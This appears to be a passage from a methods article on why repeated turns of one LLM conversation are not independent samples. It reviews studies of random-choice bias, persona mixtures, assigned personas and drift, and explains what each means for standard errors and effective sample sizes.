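You can't identify the pattern from the average alone. In the running example with $w = 1/2$, half of all 30-turn conversations contain no B and the rest contain about 15. A model that always repeated the cycle A-A-A-B would give seven or eight Bs in every conversation. Both models answer B a quarter of the time overall.

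### The same question thirty times

*B-score* (2025) asked eight models 36 questions, each in 30 fresh contexts and for 30 turns of one conversation, over ten runs. The questions called for a random choice, an opinion or a fact.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a random digit, it chose 7 about 70 per cent of the time in fresh contexts but about 10 per cent of the time in conversation, which is how often it would choose 7 if it picked all ten digits equally. On random questions with four options, it gave its most common answer 77 per cent of the time in fresh contexts and 29 per cent in conversation, close to the 25 per cent that equal choice would give. On opinion questions, the share fell from 89 to 68 per cent.

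An ideal mixture can't produce these falls, because its average share is the same at every turn. Ten conversations are enough to show this. Even if every conversation were either all 7s or had none, with a true average of 70 per cent, only about one in 7,000 studies would have fewer than two all-7s conversations out of ten.

Someone who treated the 300 conversation turns as fresh draws would estimate the model's rate of 7s at 10 per cent, with a standard error of 1.7 points. This estimate is 60 points below the rate in fresh contexts, and clustering the standard error would not correct it, because the turns measure the rate in long conversations. For that rate, the standard error may be too large. A model that balances its answers gives close to three 7s in every conversation, so the conversations vary less than they would if the turns were independent.

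### Random choices in newer models

Models newer than GPT-4o (2024) are no better at choosing randomly in fresh contexts. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told models to act as a security guard and pick one of four servers to inspect, choosing each with equal probability. In 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked server C 70 per cent of the time and servers A and D less than 1 per cent of the time combined. In other tests, changing the temperature did not solve the problem.

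Much of this bias seems to come from post-training. Gu and colleagues asked models for a random digit with reasoning switched off and read the probabilities of the first token. Qwen3 8B gave its most likely digit a probability of 66 per cent, while the pre-trained version gave no digit more than 14 per cent. The two versions of OLMo 3 7B differed just as much. Fresh contexts can therefore give nearly identical replies because post-training has concentrated the model's probabilities, even if they were widely spread before.

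To study the effect of history, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro its earlier choices as a list in the prompt, so this was not quite a conversation. They compared three ways of sampling digits from 0 to 9:

| What the model sees | Distribution of digits | Relation to earlier digits |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier digits | Strongly biased | None |
| All earlier digits | Roughly even | Slight tendency to move away from recent ones |
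| Only the last digit | Strongly biased | Jumps between 1 or 2 and 7 |

When the model saw the full list, the correlation between a digit and each of the next ten was slightly negative, which Gu and colleagues call repulsive behaviour. When it saw only the last digit, the correlation was strong and changed sign at every step, probably because a model that sees one digit can avoid repeating it but can't tell which digits are overdue. The full-list result agrees with *B-score*, at least for requests that explicitly ask for randomness.

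When draws are negatively correlated, treating them as independent understates the evidence about the average of the sequence. If neighbouring values had a correlation of −0.2 that faded with distance as in the earlier formula for neighbouring turns, 100 values would give as much evidence about the average as 150 independent ones. In 18 of the 113 tests, Schessl also used measures that tended to reverse from turn to turn, but correcting for dependence did not make any insignificant result significant.

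A precise average can still be misleading. A sequence that alternates between 7 and either 1 or 2 averages about 4.3, close to the 4.5 expected from evenly spread digits, even though most digits never appear. None of these sequences estimates how often the model gives each digit in a fresh context.

### Does a stable answer show a preference?

*B-score* is named after its measure of bias, which is an answer's share of responses in fresh contexts minus its share in one conversation. For GPT-4o's answer of 7, the score is about 0.6. The researchers interpret a large positive score as bias. They interpret an answer that is equally common in both settings as a sign of a genuine preference, or of knowledge if the question is factual.

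This interpretation fails for a mixture. Suppose one persona always prefers tea, another always prefers coffee, and each has a weight of 1/2. The answers within each conversation all agree, and the average share of tea is 50 per cent under both sampling schemes, so the score is zero even though the model has two opposite preferences rather than one. A model with no preference that picks its first answer at random and then copies it produces the same data.

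A large score doesn't show that a preference is absent either. A model asked repeatedly for a random digit has reason to balance its answers, and someone who asks for a favourite colour 30 times may seem to want a different answer. When opinion questions were repeated in a conversation, GPT-4o still gave its usual answer two-thirds of the time, which suggests that the preference persisted while the repetition encouraged some variety.

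One way to distinguish preference from copying is to plant answers that the model seldom gives. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this with a personality test of 120 statements, such as "Love to daydream", which a model rates from very accurate to very inaccurate. They replaced all the model's earlier answers with the middle option, which models normally chose two or three times per test. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo then chose it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it every time. Gemini and Llama were copying, so their consistency would not be evidence of a preference. The GPT models copied too, but gave other answers to most statements.

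The main experiment in *CAPE* compared answers to each statement in isolation with answers in one session that kept all the earlier ones. The researchers ran the test at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and counted the statements that got the same score all three times:

| Model | Isolated statements | One session |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 72% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 71% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 94% |
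| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 24% |

The history seems to have pulled separate sessions towards a shared pattern, although temperature may explain part of the increases. In an ideal mixture at temperature 1, each session would settle into its own persona, so the answers within it would fit together better. Separate sessions would not agree more, because the overall chance of each answer to a given statement would be the same as in isolation. The two GPT models' personality profiles also changed considerably between the two conditions.

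Treating the 120 answers from one session as independent would therefore overstate the evidence about a model's profile in fresh contexts. Reordering the statements to group them by trait changed the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, but not those of the two GPT models.

These models are old, but a larger experiment on open models shows that earlier answers still influence later ones. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested 22 models with pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong fixed the model's first answer as yes or no and measured how this changed the odds of a yes to the second question. The effect depended mostly on one direction in the model's internal state, and removing that direction left at most 17 per cent of the effect in any model.

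However, a yes does not always make another yes more likely. When Armstrong pushed the state towards "yes" along this direction, the odds of a yes to the second question moved the opposite way for at most 21 per cent of questions in three raw pre-trained models, but for 14 to 49 per cent in their instruction-tuned versions. The figure was 96 per cent for a later release, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and changing only the system prompt reversed the direction's effect. The same model may therefore become more likely to repeat a yes under one prompt and less likely under another, so a correlation measured with one prompt may have the opposite sign with the next.

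A mixture would produce some of this influence. In the main version of the experiment, the model is told to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey, so its first answer is evidence about which adult is speaking.

### Several rankings in one model

A model's choices can also reveal several preference rankings without a long conversation. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open models, with no persona assigned, to choose between two items, such as which joke was funnier or which person a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. A single ranking with random errors cannot produce such a cycle, and the cycles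 persisted after controls for wording, order and labels.

A mixture of rankings can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose a model has three equally weighted personas that rank three items A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. In fresh contexts, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of this kind and calculated the effective number of rankings, which is lower when a few have most of the weight. On the car dilemmas, it was 3.9 for GPT-OSS 20B and 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B. On jokes, it was 3.1 for Gemma 4 31B, so a model can have one ranking for one subject and several for another.

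The fit uses single choices, so it assumes that each component is a consistent ranking. Asking for all three comparisons in one conversation would test this assumption more directly. In the example, three answers from separate fresh contexts form a cycle a third of the time, while three answers from one persona never do. Answers from one conversation are therefore more informative than the same number of fresh draws for testing whether the choices come from consistent rankings, but less informative for estimating how often A beats B. The test would have to allow for a model's earlier answers influencing later ones for reasons unrelated to a ranking.

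### Assigned personas

Two studies from 2026, by overlapping groups of researchers, measured personas both between and within conversations. Each study assigned the model a persona in the prompt.

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, had seven models play people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms. In 3,473 separate runs, the model described a working day and filled in a questionnaire with scores from 0 to 36. Three of the seven models then rated the descriptions without seeing the persona prompt. The second experiment had 1,370 conversations of 18 turns each, with both measures taken after turns 6, 12 and 18. The sources of variation in the scores were:

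| Source of variation | Self-report, separate runs | Observers, separate runs | Self-report, conversations | Observers, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned persona | 92.3% | 89.5% | 90.8% | 80.3% |
| Model | 0.3% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Prompt wording | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Conversation | – | – | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| Turn | – | – | 0% | 1.3% |
| Remainder | 6.8% | 7.2% | 2.6% | 6.9% |

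The persona's share is large because the researchers chose very different personas. The average self-report was 1.2 for the low level and 29.0 for the high level. The rows for conversation and remainder matter more to someone who repeats one persona. Leaving out the change between turns, these rows give an intraclass correlation of about 0.68 for self-reports and 0.45 for observer ratings. Three measurements from one conversation would then carry only as much information about a persona's average score as 1.3 independent self-reports or 1.6 independent observer ratings, so counting them as three would overstate the evidence.

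These correlations are probably higher than they would be for repeated conversations with a single model. The analysis has no separate term for differences in how models play each persona, so those differences can appear as differences between conversations. The observers also based each rating on the whole conversation up to that point, so their later ratings partly covered the same turns as their earlier ones.

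Drift causes a different problem. Between turns 6 and 18, the observers' ratings of the high-level persona fell by 3.5 points on average, while its self-reports rose by 0.2. The ratings fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 and by 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pooling all the turns would therefore understate how strongly the persona shows at the start of a fresh conversation, and neither a correction to the standard error nor the model's self-reports would reveal this.

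The other speaker seems to contribute a lot to the drift. In a follow-up with student personas, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) found that observers' ratings of the high-level persona fell by 4.0 points in unscripted conversations but by only 0.1 in scripted ones. A persona may therefore look stable or unstable depending on what the other speaker says.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, used five published cases with known scores on a clinical questionnaire. For each case, they did 50 separate runs per model and prompt version, and 20 conversations with measurements after 3, 6 and 9 exchanges. Scores hardly varied between runs. For 30 per cent of the combinations of question and condition, the model gave the same answer in all 50 runs. By the rule of three, it could still give a different answer up to about 6 per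 cent of the time for any one such combination.

Averaging 50 runs gave precise scores, with a standard error of about 0.03 on the questionnaire's six-point scale, but the models overstated severity by 0.7 to 1.8 points on average. The mildest case had a true score of 2.64, and the models' averages for it ranged from 4.08 to 5.37.

During the conversations, scores rose by another 0.08 to 0.22 points in four of the five models tested and fell slightly in the fifth. Pooling turns would therefore exaggerate the self-reported severity found early in a fresh conversation, but it would make the persona look weaker in the observers' ratings of ADHD symptoms. The direction of the error depends on the persona and the measure.

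In the study of eating disorders, the assigned case accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in scores and the choice of model for 49 per cent. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found almost the reverse, largely because their personas ranged from low to high symptoms, while all five patients in the eating disorder study had a serious disorder. Variance shares like these depend as much on the experimenters' choice of personas as on the models.

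### Why assigned personas do not reveal the mixture

Like a user's opening message, a persona prompt shifts the weights before the first reply. In the running example, suppose a prompt that asks for unpredictable answers is 1,000 times as likely to precede text by the variable persona as text by the steady one. The prompt would raise the variable persona's weight to 99.9 per cent if it started at 50 per cent, and to 91 per cent if it started at 1 per cent. The share of B in fresh contexts would be 50 per cent in the first case and about 45 per cent in the second, although the original weights differ fiftyfold.

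To recover the original weight, an observer would need to know the factor of 1,000 precisely, and nobody has measured it for prompts like those in the two studies. Their results show how reliably a model can play a persona when told to, but not how often it adopts that persona by itself. A model that plays a villain flawlessly on request might never become one in ordinary use.

The runs without an assigned persona are more useful for studying the mixture of personas. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues included 50 such runs per model. The standard deviation of self-reports was 0.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.3 for DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek may have several stable personas or a single one that fills in questionnaires erratically, and one score per run isn't enough to tell which. Repeated measurements within each of many conversations could show the difference, because stable personas would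 make the conversations differ consistently.

Haase and colleagues also ran a control without a persona. Its scores covered nearly the whole scale, but most of this spread came from differences between models. Pooling several models' replies would make it look as though one model had a wide mixture of personas.

### Longer and more ordinary conversations

Other experiments changed the questions as the conversation went on. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) modelled conversations as Markov chains to measure how far behaviours such as giving false information persist. They found that a behaviour tends to continue once it has appeared. Some questions occurred in several of their 100 conversations, and Llama 3.1 sometimes showed the behaviour in one conversation but not in another on the same question. Because conversations settle in this way, counting turns as fresh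 draws would overstate the evidence about how often the behaviour occurs in new conversations. The settling could come from a mixture of personas or from a model copying its own earlier behaviour.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) checked whether settling had affected a study of medical decisions. The original experiment gave a model all the scenarios in one session, and the researchers repeated it on all 19 model configurations using separate sessions. Models chose between patients at random in 83 per cent of answers in one session and 64 per cent in separate ones. The study's main patterns were the same in both versions. One session was therefore enough to identify the most common answer, but it overstated its frequency in fresh contexts by 19 percentage points.

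Average results sometimes barely differ between fresh contexts and one conversation. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer 500 maths questions, repeating each one nine times in its own conversation. Accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 2.8 per cent across turns. When they told the model to "think again" instead, accuracy fell by about ten points over nine turns. Repeating a maths question may therefore have little effect on accuracy in itself, unlike repeating a request for random digits, which affects the answers.

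But stable accuracy doesn't make the nine answers independent. A model that repeats its first answer every time, right or wrong, also has constant accuracy. If repeated answers to a question had a correlation of 0.9, nine of them would provide as much evidence as 1.1 answers to separate questions. Counting them as nine separate answers would greatly overstate the evidence about accuracy on maths questions in general, even though the average was correct.

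The subject of the conversation also affects drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked three open models' internal states along a direction that separates the usual Assistant from other characters. In philosophy and therapy conversations, the models often moved away from the Assistant or started further from it, while in coding conversations they generally stayed close. Writing conversations sometimes started further away and then moved back. A coding session would therefore understate how often the model leaves its usual persona in therapy conversations, no matter how many turns it had.

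In real chats, earlier turns also contain information that the latest message depends on. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared answers given with the whole conversation and answers to its last message alone. An estimated 45 per cent differed in substance (95 per cent interval, 34 to 56 per cent). Answers given with the whole conversation also scored higher for user satisfaction, 3.80 against 3.31 out of 4. Much of this difference could arise without any change of persona. For example, a model cannot follow "Make it shorter" without the text it refers to, and even two fresh answers to the same message may differ in substance. To isolate the effect of a persona, an experimenter would have to keep the information in the context fixed, change only the style or attitude of the model's earlier replies, and sample several answers to each version.
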